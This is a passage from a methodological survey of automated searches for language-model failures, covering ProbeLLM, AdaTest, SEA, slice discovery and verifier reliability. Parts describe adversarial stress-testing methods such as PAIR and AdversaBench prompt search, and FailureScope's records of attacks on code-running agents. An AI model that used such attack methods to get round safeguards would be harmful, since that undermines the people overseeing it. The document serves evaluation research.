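ProbeLLM has the highest yield in every row, but the methods had different starting points. AutoDetect and PAIR each ran 200 times, starting each run from randomly chosen benchmark questions and stopping after a few rounds. ProbeLLM started from questions the model had already failed, and could keep returning to whichever ones led to more failures. PAIR also stopped rewriting a question as soon as the model answered it well enough. Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as "a reference point rather than a strict competitor". The comparison shows that their whole system has a high yield, but not how much of that yield comes from dividing the budget between two trees.

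Questions deeper in the trees failed more often on four of the five benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, the failure rate fell slightly at the fourth level, which Huang and colleagues attribute to questions becoming redundant. This selection rule should produce higher failure rates at greater depth, because the program goes deeper where earlier questions failed, so a tester can't tell from the rates whether the deeper failures are new.

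In every setting, a test cost less than $0.10 on average, including writing the question and judging the answer. On HellaSwag, a local test cost up to $0.048 and a broad one up to $0.083, so the money for ten broad tests would pay for about 17 local ones. On MMLU, local tests cost slightly more than broad ones. The selection rule ignores these differences, so a tester with a fixed budget would need to divide each tree's expected benefit by its cost.

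### Why the ratio did not predict the error rate

In the main experiment, the share of tests that went to the broad tree ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this share and the error rate, which was high in some runs with mostly local tests and in some more balanced runs. They conclude that adapting the split during the search matters more than any fixed ratio.

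The data can't show whether the ratio affects the error rate, because the program chose the ratio in every run. Suppose local questions work best on one model and broad questions work best on another. A program that adapts well will use different ratios for the two and may reach a 60% error rate on both. The results would then show no link between ratio and error rate, just as they would if the ratio made no difference, even though swapping the ratios would lower the error rate on both models.

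The appendix adds that relying too heavily on either tree "does not reliably improve failure discovery". But neither the main paper nor the appendix reports a run that used only one tree, so we can't tell whether both trees together find more failures than either one alone with the same number of tests. That comparison would also have to count distinct failure modes, because error rate alone would favour whichever tree found the failures that are easiest to repeat.

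### Later comparisons at equal budgets

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compare ways of dividing a fixed budget. They recorded 824 runs of an airline customer-service agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, on 70 tasks. They then replayed these runs under different rules for choosing the next task. They scored each failure by how much harm it could do, from 1 point for a failed flight search to 5 points for a failure on a task that calls for an irreversible action.

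Their rule, a form of *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task. At every step, it draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by that task's points, and runs the task with the highest result. Tasks with few runs have wide ranges, so the rule sometimes draws a high rate for one of them and runs it again. The full version also uses features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures on tasks it hasn't run.

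With 50 runs, the new rule earned 86% of the highest possible score, compared with 25% for running every task equally often. A simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest product of points and observed failure rate, earned 82%. The simpler rule was slightly ahead at 100 runs, but the new rule led by 90% to 83% at 300 runs. With 700 of the 824 runs, even equal allocation earned 81%, because any method had to use most of the available runs.

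This experiment shows that an adaptive rule can find many more serious failures than an even split when the budget is small. It doesn't show that the rule finds more failure modes, because repeated failures add to the score without a cap. If one irreversible booking error happens ten times, the rule gets 50 points for what is probably a single problem. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also point out that an even split can be better for estimating a model's average accuracy.

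The size of the budget also mattered in *FailureScope* (2026), which divides tests between clusters of tasks to estimate each cluster's failure rate. With 25 tests for 25 clusters, an even split gives each cluster one test, below the paper's minimum of three for a reliable estimate, and giving larger clusters more tests worked better. With 100 tests or more, the even split did slightly better because it didn't neglect small clusters. Estimating failure rates is a third aim, alongside finding failures and finding modes, and it leads to a different division of the budget.

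A tester could check ProbeLLM's split directly by running the same program for 100 tests with only the local tree, 100 with only the broad tree and 100 with both, starting from the same failures each time. At less than $0.10 per test, this would cost under $30 for one model and one benchmark. A person who didn't know which run each failure came from could sort all the failures into modes together. The tester could then calculate the capped score for several values of *m* and see at which cap, if any, the combined search beats both of the others.

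## Whether model errors form clusters, and how the clusters are drawn

Testers who search near a known failure assume that an error on one input makes an error on a similar input more likely. If they report that a model has, for example, 11 failure modes, they make the stronger assumption that its errors fall into a small number of groups that a person could name.

Suppose a model gets 1% of sums wrong with three-digit numbers, 10% with six-digit numbers and 50% with nine-digit numbers. Searching near a failure on a nine-digit sum is likely to find more failures, but the error rate rises smoothly with length, so there is no clear boundary between groups. Conversely, a program that fails only on multiples of 4 has one easily named group of failures, but the numbers next to each failure pass. The assumptions that failures lie close together and that they form distinct groups therefore need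 separate evidence.

### The same question with different documents

Asking a model the same question twice with different details directly tests the assumption about neighbours. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 47 questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications, such as which deposits count as large. A program generated bank statements and application forms, then edited them so that each question had a known answer. For each question and type of answer (yes or no, or a list with or without entries), the program produced two sets of documents.

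The researchers measured how errors carry over with a *risk ratio*:

RR = P(second version wrong | first wrong) / P(second version wrong | first right).

A ratio of 1 would mean that an error on one version gives no evidence about whether the other fails. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two percentages instead of their ratio. If both versions fail equally often, this difference is 100 times the correlation between the two results.

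| Model | Wrong overall | Second wrong after an error | Second wrong after a success | Risk ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 | 67.2 |
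| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 | 56.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 | 57.8 |

Errors carried over strongly in all seven models, but the models' ranking depends on the measure. Mistral has the lowest ratio, though its gap is about the same as GPT-5.5's.

Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But the figures could also arise if errors were random and some questions were harder than others. Suppose a model fails 80% of the time on a hard quarter of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest, with chance deciding each answer separately. It would get 24% of answers wrong, and it would fail the second version of a question 68% of the time after an error on the first and 10% after a correct answer. That ratio of 6.9 is almost the same as GPT-5.5's. A faulty reference answer could also raise the ratio,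 because the researchers wrote one editing function per question, and a mistake in it could make every version look like a failure.

Whichever explanation is right, a tester who sees one failure should expect the same question to fail again with new documents. The evidence covers only 94 pairs, which each model answered three times. Because both members of a pair contain the same question, the evidence doesn't show whether an error on one question makes an error on a different question more likely.

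In another experiment from the same study, researchers changed only the sender's name on a bank transfer and asked the seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. Overall, the models labeled transfers as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the sender had an English name and 46.4% when the name was Spanish or French. The rate was 92.4% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts, but 52.9% when the same names were spelled in Latin letters. Here the errors do form a group that is easy to describe, and the drop for respelled names shows that the script accounts for much of it. The researchers had identified this risk by hand before testing for it.

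### Similarity inside the model

MortarBench treats two inputs as similar when their text is similar. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure how close two concepts are inside the model. A language model represents a concept as one or more directions in a space of many dimensions. It has more features to store than dimensions, so some directions have to be close together, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that features with close directions interfere when an input requires them at the same time, causing the model to make mistakes.

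For a combination of *n* features with directions a₁ to aₙ, they define the interference as

CI = the largest value, over all features *i*, of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the other features *j*. Take three features A, B and C, with cosines of 0.1 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.8 between B and C. The sums are 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.0 for C, so the interference is 1.0/3, or about 0.33. Three features at right angles to one another would score 0.

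The researchers estimate each direction from inputs that contain the concept, so they can score a combination before writing a test for it. They first tried this on SCAN, an artificial set of commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". They trained small models on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most interference, and rose almost steadily as they added commands with less interference. Lu and colleagues report the same relationship in large language models, both for questions that require chaining facts together and for facts recalled in different languages.

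The method still needs some test results, because the researchers use a tenth of the data to choose which layer of the model to measure. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models.

If the hypothesis is right, errors carry over between inputs that look different because any input that combines the same two clashing concepts is at risk. But a model could still have thousands of small failure modes, each with a clear name, since a thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs.

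### Groups that arise by chance

Research on the second assumption began largely with image classifiers. A *slice* is a subset of test inputs that have something in common, such as photos taken at night. *Slice discovery* methods search a set of inputs with known results for slices on which the model does badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the best known. It embeds images and text in the same space, groups images that resemble each other in both content and errors, and labels each group with the phrases closest to it.

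The known weakness of such methods is that they can build a group around a few accidental errors. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of photos completely at random, and a program divides 1,000 photos into 100 groups of ten similar ones. On average, seven of these groups will contain three or more failures, so the program can report seven slices with at least three times the normal failure rate. A person looking at the ten similar photos in a slice can usually find a name for them, but the classifier would still fail on only 10% of new photos of the same kind.

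The groups that people found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as those from automatic clustering. This may be partly because AdaVision's users kept retrieving new images for each topic, so if a group had formed by chance, the model would soon have stopped failing on it.

An automatic method can make a similar check by proposing groups from one part of the data and measuring them on the rest. In *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this with 770 human judgements of whether Llama 3-70B or Claude 3 Opus answered better. A language model proposed categories from 30% of the data, and the researchers kept those where Llama's share of wins differed from its overall share by more than 10%. They then measured five categories on the remaining 70%.

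The only statistically significant difference after correcting for testing five categories was on making text more professional, where Llama won 35% of the time, against 52% overall. In three of the five categories, the difference had shrunk to less than ten percentage points. Some of these differences may still be real, because 537 judgements spread over several categories give a weak test.

For comparison, Sobhani and colleagues embedded the questions and divided them into 20 clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. The top questions in the first cluster were about quantum entanglement, capybaras, a video-game character and an eye condition, and the researchers saw no pattern in them. K-means always returns the number of clusters the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any.

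### Recovering groups that already have names

Some test sets come with labels such as school subjects, so researchers can check whether errors are concentrated under certain labels without searching for groups at all. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured two things for each label, its share of all the model's errors and its *error ratio*:

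error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

The researchers looked for groups with a ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model fails on at least one question in three. They used parts of MMLU and also MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards.

| Test set | Model | Groups that qualify | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo | all 5 | 100% |
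| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Some groups have high failure rates, but the first row is poor evidence of clustering, because a model that is bad at every subject will meet this threshold in all of them. In the last row, nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors fall under standards where it usually gets the answer right. Other labels might fit the errors better, since the curriculum wasn't designed to describe how language models fail.

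Stringham and colleagues then hid the labels and tested whether four methods could recover the qualifying groups from the questions and results. A language model rated, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), how well each method's best description matched each known group. The table covers seven combinations of model and test set, or six for the last method.

| Method | How it works | Lowest | Highest | Average |
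|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads all the failures and describes what they share | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| D5 | GPT-4o compares failures with successes | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | clusters embeddings, then describes each cluster and refines the description | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mapper graphs | merges overlapping clusters that contain many errors, then describes them | 1.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

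The researchers read the descriptions themselves and found that those scoring 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those scoring 3 often left out something essential. By that standard, direct prompting came fairly close to usable descriptions on average, and the two embedding-based methods did worse. Results were mixed when the methods were also given the target model's reasoning.

Direct prompting and mapper graphs both got their highest scores on MMLU mathematics, where all five subjects qualified, so a method could do well just by listing the topics of the failing questions. On GPT-4o's one qualifying group, direct prompting scored only 3.0, perhaps because most of the failures it was given came from outside that group. False descriptions also don't lower a method's score.

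Even a correct name helps only if people can tell which inputs it covers. In another experiment, 20 people read automatically generated descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting when it would fail. But on questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 64% to 12%. On the topics where people did worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the questions.

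### How ProbeLLM draws its clusters

ProbeLLM writes new questions, so it has no ready-made labels to check against. Huang and colleagues embed each failing question together with GPT-5.2's description of the error, then group the embeddings with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN.

HDBSCAN finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points. The user sets the minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters. Suppose seven failures lie along a line at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 10. With a minimum size of three, the algorithm finds two clusters and leaves out the failure at 10. With a minimum of four, it finds none.

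Next, a language model reads a few failures from the centre of each cluster and a few from the edge, and describes the cluster. Each edge failure comes with the nearest question that the target answered correctly. In the car-wash example, a failure at 100 metres might come with a success at 200 metres. The failures alone could suggest that the target gets car-wash questions wrong, but the success shows that distance matters. If the two questions differ in several ways, though, the pair doesn't show which difference matters.

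### What the number of clusters measures

The ProbeLLM paper compares its clusters with clusters of failures from existing benchmarks. The number of failures in each set of clusters is the number of clusters times their average size.

| Target model | Benchmark clusters | Failures in them | ProbeLLM clusters | Failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |
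| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |

ProbeLLM's failures form 2.5 to 5.5 times as many clusters, and the number of failures can't explain this. For Llama, almost the same number of failures gives 19 clusters instead of four.

This might be because some of ProbeLLM's clusters are families of variations on a single question. Suppose the local search changes a name in one failing question ten times, and eight of the variations fail. The original and those eight variations lie close together in the embedding, so HDBSCAN may well group them into a cluster. Nine failures from a benchmark don't derive from the same question and will usually lie further apart. A tester could check this explanation by keeping one failure from each family and clustering again.

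The same doubt applies to a second comparison, in which Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks before clustering them. Few clusters contained both kinds, which they take as evidence that ProbeLLM finds new failure modes. But variations on one question would also tend to form their own cluster.

Many failures belong to no cluster. The *noise rate*, the share of failures that HDBSCAN leaves out, ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's 11 clusters therefore cover only about half of its 293 failures in 500 tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 37.0% for ProbeLLM, 60.9% for AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR. The researchers take this to mean that ProbeLLM's discoveries are cleaner, but "noise" here means only that a failure has too few close neighbours. By that definition, a genuine error counts as noise if it is unlike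 any other, and ten copies of a faulty question could form a cluster.

### More failures, more clusters

Across the 12 target models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864 with the average error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates fail in more diverse ways, and that the number of clusters is a meaningful measure of this diversity.

A much simpler rule gives nearly the same numbers. Clusters for the four models in the table above hold about 12 failures on average, and if about 40% of failures stay outside the clusters, there should be one cluster for every 20 failures. With 500 tests per model, the rule predicts 10 clusters for DeepSeek (the actual number was 10), 15 for Claude (11), 16 for Ministral (18) and 20 for Llama (19). A model that fails twice as often will tend to have twice as many clusters, even if its errors are no more varied.

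The rule of about one cluster per 20 failures also holds when the same model faces different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 124 of 400 questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its failures formed six clusters (124/20 = 6.2). It failed 224 of 400 questions written by Llama-3.3-70B, and those failures formed 11 (224/20 = 11.2). The number of clusters therefore can't be a property of the target model alone.

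The comparison between model generations raises the same problem. Each model in the next table took 400 tests.

| Model | Release | Failures | Failures ÷ 20 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 301 | 15.1 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 250 | 12.5 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 142 | 7.1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 114 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 322 | 16.1 | 16 |
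| Mistral-7B | May 2024 | 310 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 297 | 14.9 | 19 |
| Ministral-3-8B | December 2025 | 228 | 11.4 | 16 |

The number of clusters fell from 16 to five across the OpenAI models, and Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models are "closing off entire categories of logical loopholes". But the number of failures fell almost as fast, and the simple rule predicts a drop from 15 clusters to six. Across the Mistral models, failures fell by 29% from the oldest to the newest, while the number of clusters stayed at 16. The newest Mistral model's errors may be more varied relative to their number, or the number of clusters may vary by chance from one search to the next.

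To separate the diversity of failures from their number, a tester could draw the same number of failures from each model, say 100, cluster them, and repeat the draw many times. Any remaining difference in the number of clusters would not come from one model failing more often.

### Choosing how finely to divide the errors

Huang and colleagues also tested how much their clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings, with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they measured how often the pair did so across all settings. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, which the researchers consider stable. At 0.55, however, such a pair is separated under almost half of the settings on average.

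This test also doesn't show how the number of clusters changes with the minimum cluster size. Ministral-14B's 18 clusters contained an average of 10.6 failures each. With a minimum size of 15, most would have to merge or disappear, and the tester would report far fewer failure modes from the same failures. The minimum size would also affect any estimate of how many modes remain unfound.

Testers can partly choose whether clusters reflect topics or types of error. Adding error descriptions to the embeddings should favour types of error, but topics can still dominate. One of GPT-5.2's clusters was named after hyperfine splitting, a subject in spectroscopy, which identifies the topic of the questions but not what the model got wrong.

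People face the same choice when they sort errors by hand. Toles and colleagues read 36 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and put 34 of them into four groups: misclassified transactions, failure to match amounts, lack of domain knowledge, and misread instructions. These groups cover far more of the errors than Claude's 11 clusters did, but only because they are broadly named. "Lack of domain knowledge" includes both treating every wire transfer as international and treating deposits by a co-borrower as needing no further documents. A developer can count these as one failure mode when checking whether the model needs more financial knowledge, but should count them as two when planning to correct each mistake with its own line in the prompt.

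## Whether the added failures are real and share a cause

Every reported failure is an output that the verifier rejected, and verifiers sometimes reject correct outputs. The reference answer may be wrong, the question may have two fair readings, or the target may not be required to handle the input.

Suppose the target fails 5% of 1,000 tests, and the verifier catches every real failure but also rejects 5% of correct outputs. The verifier reports the 50 wrong outputs and about 48 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly half of the reported failures are false. With the same verifier, this share rises when the target fails less often.

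| True failure rate | Real failures | False failures | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |

### How a search collects the verifier's mistakes

These figures assume that the tester chose the tests without looking at earlier results. But most search methods go back to wherever the verifier rejected outputs, whether the answer or the rejection was wrong.

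A search can increase its yield of reported failures while finding fewer real errors. Suppose the target fails 30% of the questions on one topic, where all the reference answers are right. On a second topic, it answers everything correctly, but the generator got 60% of the reference answers wrong. With 50 tests on each topic, the verifier reports 45 failures, of which 15 are real. A search that shifts tests toward the topic with the higher rejection rate might give the second topic 90 of the 100 tests. The verifier would then report 57 failures, of which three are real.

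AdaTest is open to this problem because it ranks suggested tests by how badly the target seems to do on them. In an example from Ribeiro and Lundberg, one suggested test would fail a sentiment classifier for labeling "I am tired of being silenced" negative. The sentence is negative, so the test was wrong. Such a test ranks higher the more confident the classifier is in its correct answer, and AdaTest relies on the user to reject it.

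Rerunning a test doesn't reveal that its reference answer is wrong, because a target that always answers correctly will fail every time. Close variations of the test often share the defect. For example, "I'm going to the car wash 50 metres away, should I walk or drive?" could come from someone who left the car there that morning. A verifier that accepts only "drive" would wrongly reject "walk" at 50 metres, and would do the same if the distance were changed to 60 or 70.

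Most flagged failures can be false even when rejections don't guide the search. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether models keep to their documented behaviour when a prompt is reworded, and it writes its prompts without using the target's responses. An automated judge flagged 312 failures, and people confirmed 19, so the raw count would have overstated the number of failures by a factor of about 16.

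### What people checked

SEA searches Wikipedia for paragraphs near earlier failures and generates questions from them. Song and colleagues drew 1,000 of these questions at random from all 20 rounds. Five students compared each answer with the question's source paragraph and found every answer present and correct. If the sample is representative, probably fewer than about 0.3% of all the generated questions have answers that would fail this check.

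However, the students had the paragraph in front of them and the target did not. Nobody could answer "In which year did the gallery move to its current building?" from the question alone, but this check would pass it because a paragraph about one gallery gives a clear answer. The check would also pass a question based on an outdated paragraph. SEA rephrases its questions, so one defective question can count several times towards the 50% error rate that turns a paragraph into a seed. The comparison therefore does not support Song and colleagues' conclusion that all the generated questions are reliable.

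Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether the questions were fair by showing five annotators ProbeLLM's questions with the reference answers and supporting evidence. On average, the annotators rated 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and accepted 93.6% of the reference answers. ProbeLLM scored higher than AutoDetect and PAIR on all three measures. The annotators also judged a sample of the target models' outputs and agreed with the verifier, GPT-5.2, every time.

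That perfect agreement doesn't show that the reference answers are correct, since the annotators and GPT-5.2 compared each output with the same reference. The appendices also don't say how many outputs were sampled. With 50 outputs, for example, perfect agreement would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6%.

The 6.4% of reference answers that the annotators didn't accept matter most when the target is strong. If a target answers all of those questions correctly, every one becomes a false failure. These would make up 8% of the reported failures for Llama-3.1-8B, which failed 80% of its tests on average, and 22% for GPT-5.2, which failed 29%. These figures are rough because a target will also get some of those questions wrong. A tester can measure the share of false failures directly by having people check a sample of the reported failures rather than a sample of all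 tests.

### More judges, or a record of what happened

A second verifier helps if the two make different mistakes. In the first example, two verifiers that each wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, independently, would both reject only about two of the 950 correct outputs. Fewer than 5% of the failures they agreed on would be false. But if both compare the output with the same wrong reference answer, they will make the same mistake.

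*AdversaBench* (2026) describes a system that searches for prompts on which models fail and confirms each failure with three model judges, plus another to break ties. The paper argues that a strict judge inflates the number of failures, a lenient one misses real ones, and a tester with a single judge can't detect either error.

Agreement between judges can also mislead. If two judges each reject 95 of 100 outputs but accept different ones, they agree on 90. Two judges who rejected 95% at random would agree on 90.5 on average. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

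κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. AdversaBench's tests of its judges show that raw agreement can be high while kappa is near zero when most outputs are failures, as they are in a high-yield search.

The same study found that prompts written to defeat a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on a much stronger one with 70 billion. It presents this as evidence that the prompts expose general patterns of behaviour. But faulty tests also carry over between models. A test with a wrong reference answer marks every correct answer as a failure, so it may fail the stronger model more often.

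When the target is an agent, the tester can check what it did. *FailureScope* covers 630 records of attacks on agents that could run code in a closed test environment. For one class of attacks, the study calculated the success rate twice, once from a model judge's verdicts and once from whether the network action ran. The two rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points, and the study concludes that the judge was unreliable on these attacks. A search guided by that judge would mostly have followed the judge's errors.

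### Learning rules for spurious failures

Even when the verifier is right about the output, an unreasonable input can cause a failure that doesn't reveal a fault in the system. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call these *spurious failures* in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*. They studied a network program and several cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. One was an autopilot that has to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. A test that points the aircraft's nose down fails this requirement but doesn't reveal a fault in the autopilot.

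Their method learns rules that describe which inputs fail, so a person can review a few dozen rules instead of thousands of failures. It starts with a varied set of tests and adds more of whichever result, pass or fail, is rarer. Because one run takes about half a minute on the autopilot and four and a half minutes on the network program, the method also trains seven kinds of prediction model and replaces some runs with predictions from whichever is currently most accurate.

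The predicted score is negative for a failure. If the predicted score is 8 and the model's average error is 2, the method assumes the true score is between 6 and 10 and records a pass without running the test. If the predicted score is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both failures and passes, so the method runs the test and retrains the models.

A rule learner called RIPPER then turns all the labelled tests into if-then rules, such as this one for the autopilot:

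```
IF   pitch wheel <= -28 AND throttle <= 0.1   (first 300 seconds)
THEN FAIL
```

The rule describes an aircraft with its nose down and very little engine boost. According to the aircraft's handbook, it can't be expected to climb in that state.

Jodat and colleagues evaluated the method on 16 requirements. Fifteen came from five control systems written in Simulink, a language for simulating them, and one came from the network program, which divides bandwidth between types of traffic. On new random inputs, the rules predicted the right result 83% of the time on average. They identified 88% of the failures, and 72% of the inputs they marked as failing did fail. Rules learned from adaptive random testing identified 83% of the failures, but only 57% of the inputs they marked as failing did fail.

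To look for spurious failures, the researchers kept only rules whose matching tests had all failed. A network engineer approved all seven rules for the network program. For the autopilot, they could confirm 47 of the 56 rules using the handbook, but couldn't tell whether the other nine described unreasonable inputs or real faults.

Those nine rules show why the method still needs a person. The program with the strip pattern fails whenever Y = 1, so "if Y = 1, then fail" is a perfect rule, but it describes a real fault. A rule can show where failures happen, but someone who knows what the system is supposed to handle has to decide whether those failures are real.

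A tester could try the same approach on text by recording features of each question, such as whether it gives a date. The rule "asks who holds an office and gives no date" would identify questions whose reference answers may be out of date. Jodat and colleagues add that invalid inputs still matter because a system needs safeguards against them. An ambiguous question can likewise fairly test whether a language model asks what the user meant, as long as the verifier accepts a request for clarification.

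### Evidence that failures belong together

Valid failures can still all come from one fault. Jodat and colleagues warn that slightly changing a failing numeric input may only trigger the same fault again, and that the distance between two inputs doesn't show whether their failures have different causes. Their method found far more failures than the alternatives, but they considered that margin misleading and preferred to compare the accuracy of the rules, where it led by 2% to 14%.

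For ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues tested whether people could see that the failures in a cluster belonged together. Annotators looked at five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also rated the cluster descriptions at 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. This shows that the clusters make sense to a reader, but not that the failures in them share a cause, because a person can spot a chemistry question among four about databases without knowing why the model failed any of them.

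FailureScope groups tests mainly by which models fail them. If the same three models fail both a history question and a coding task, and all the others pass both, the two tests may depend on the same ability. It formed 25 clusters from the results of 18 models on 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed. Of these clusters, 86.7% mixed questions from different benchmarks, so they don't simply reproduce the subjects.

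But difficulty alone can also produce matching results. In a second experiment with 363 conversation tasks, the largest cluster contained 162 tasks that all five models failed. The study attributes these failures mostly to long conversations. Faulty tests would produce the same pattern, because every model would fail them too.

The study's check against chance is also weak. It shuffled each model's results among the questions 1,000 times, and the clusters never fitted the shuffled data as well as the real data. But the study reused clusters drawn from the real data, which would fit that data better than a shuffled version even if the original pattern were accidental. A stronger check would draw new clusters after every shuffle.

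### Repair as a test of common cause

In the program with the block pattern, one wrong line of code caused all 81 failures, and correcting it fixes them all. A tester can't correct a line in a language model, but they can train the model on some of the failures and check the rest. If a group of failures has one cause, training on some of them should fix the held-out ones and leave other behaviour unharmed.

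For the car-wash failure, the tester could train the model on questions about car washes and hold out those about petrol stations and tyre shops. They would also need control questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a café 50 metres away for a coffee. A model that had only learned to answer "drive" would pass the held-out questions but fail the controls.

Ribeiro and Lundberg made repairs of this kind to two versions of RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, one trained to detect duplicate questions and the other to classify sentiment. They measured the effect on topics from CheckList, the template-based tool, and counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before the repairs, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

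For six failing topics per task, they alternated between searching for failures with AdaTest and training on them, until new failures became hard to find. This took three to four rounds on average and produced about 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. For comparison, they trained the same models on 50 CheckList tests per topic. In both cases, they mixed in an equal amount of the original training data so that the models could still do their original task.

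Training on the AdaTest data usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any, while training on the CheckList data often broke other topics. On duplicate questions, training on six topics with AdaTest fixed 11 topics, at least five of which were not in the training data. This is better evidence of a shared cause than passing held-out tests within a trained topic, because those tests may closely resemble the training tests. The next table shows accuracy on the standard validation data and on a harder dataset for each task.

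| Test data | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, standard | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, harder | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, standard | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The models often learned a shortcut from a single round of training. The sentiment model had wrongly labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on these, it often labeled strongly worded statements as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The duplicate-question model learned that asking how to become "more patient" and how to become "less irritable" are the same question, but then also matched "more British" with "less American". In both cases, the model could have passed held-out tests from the original topics. Ribeiro and Lundberg found the shortcuts by searching again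 after the repair, and removed them with further training.

Gao and colleagues report a similar result for images. They trained a classifier on failures that people had found with AdaVision, and its accuracy improved on unseen images of the same kinds without falling on its usual test data. It also improved on datasets with different kinds of images.

Huang and colleagues trained models on a mix of ProbeLLM failures and questions the models had answered correctly. Each model answered every question eight times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that GPT-5.2 accepted. The gains peaked at 150 to 200 examples, and accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable.

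The failures are therefore useful for training, but this experiment pooled them across clusters, so it can't show whether any one cluster has a single cause. A tester could train on half of one cluster and compare the gain on the other half with the gain on the remaining clusters. If all the clusters improved equally, the training would have had some general benefit, such as more careful reading, and the boundaries between clusters would mean little.

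Splitting a cluster at random can hide that its failures have more than one cause. If 50 of its 100 failures come from one cause and 50 from another, a random half will contain about 25 of each. Training on that half can then repair both causes, and the held-out half will improve as if there had been only one. To separate the causes, the tester has to train on failures that share a suspected feature and hold out those that lack it.

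A successful repair doesn't prove that the failures were real, either. If GPT-5.2 consistently makes the same mistake, training rewards the target for repeating it, and an evaluation with the same verifier counts this as an improvement.

A failed repair is just as hard to interpret. The tester may have used too few examples, or the missing knowledge may not carry over from one question to the next. Many of the failures that SEA found concerned artists' exhibitions. Teaching a model the dates of ten exhibitions won't teach it the date of an eleventh, even if it got all eleven wrong for the same reason, such as too little training data about them.

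## Estimating how many failure modes remain unfound

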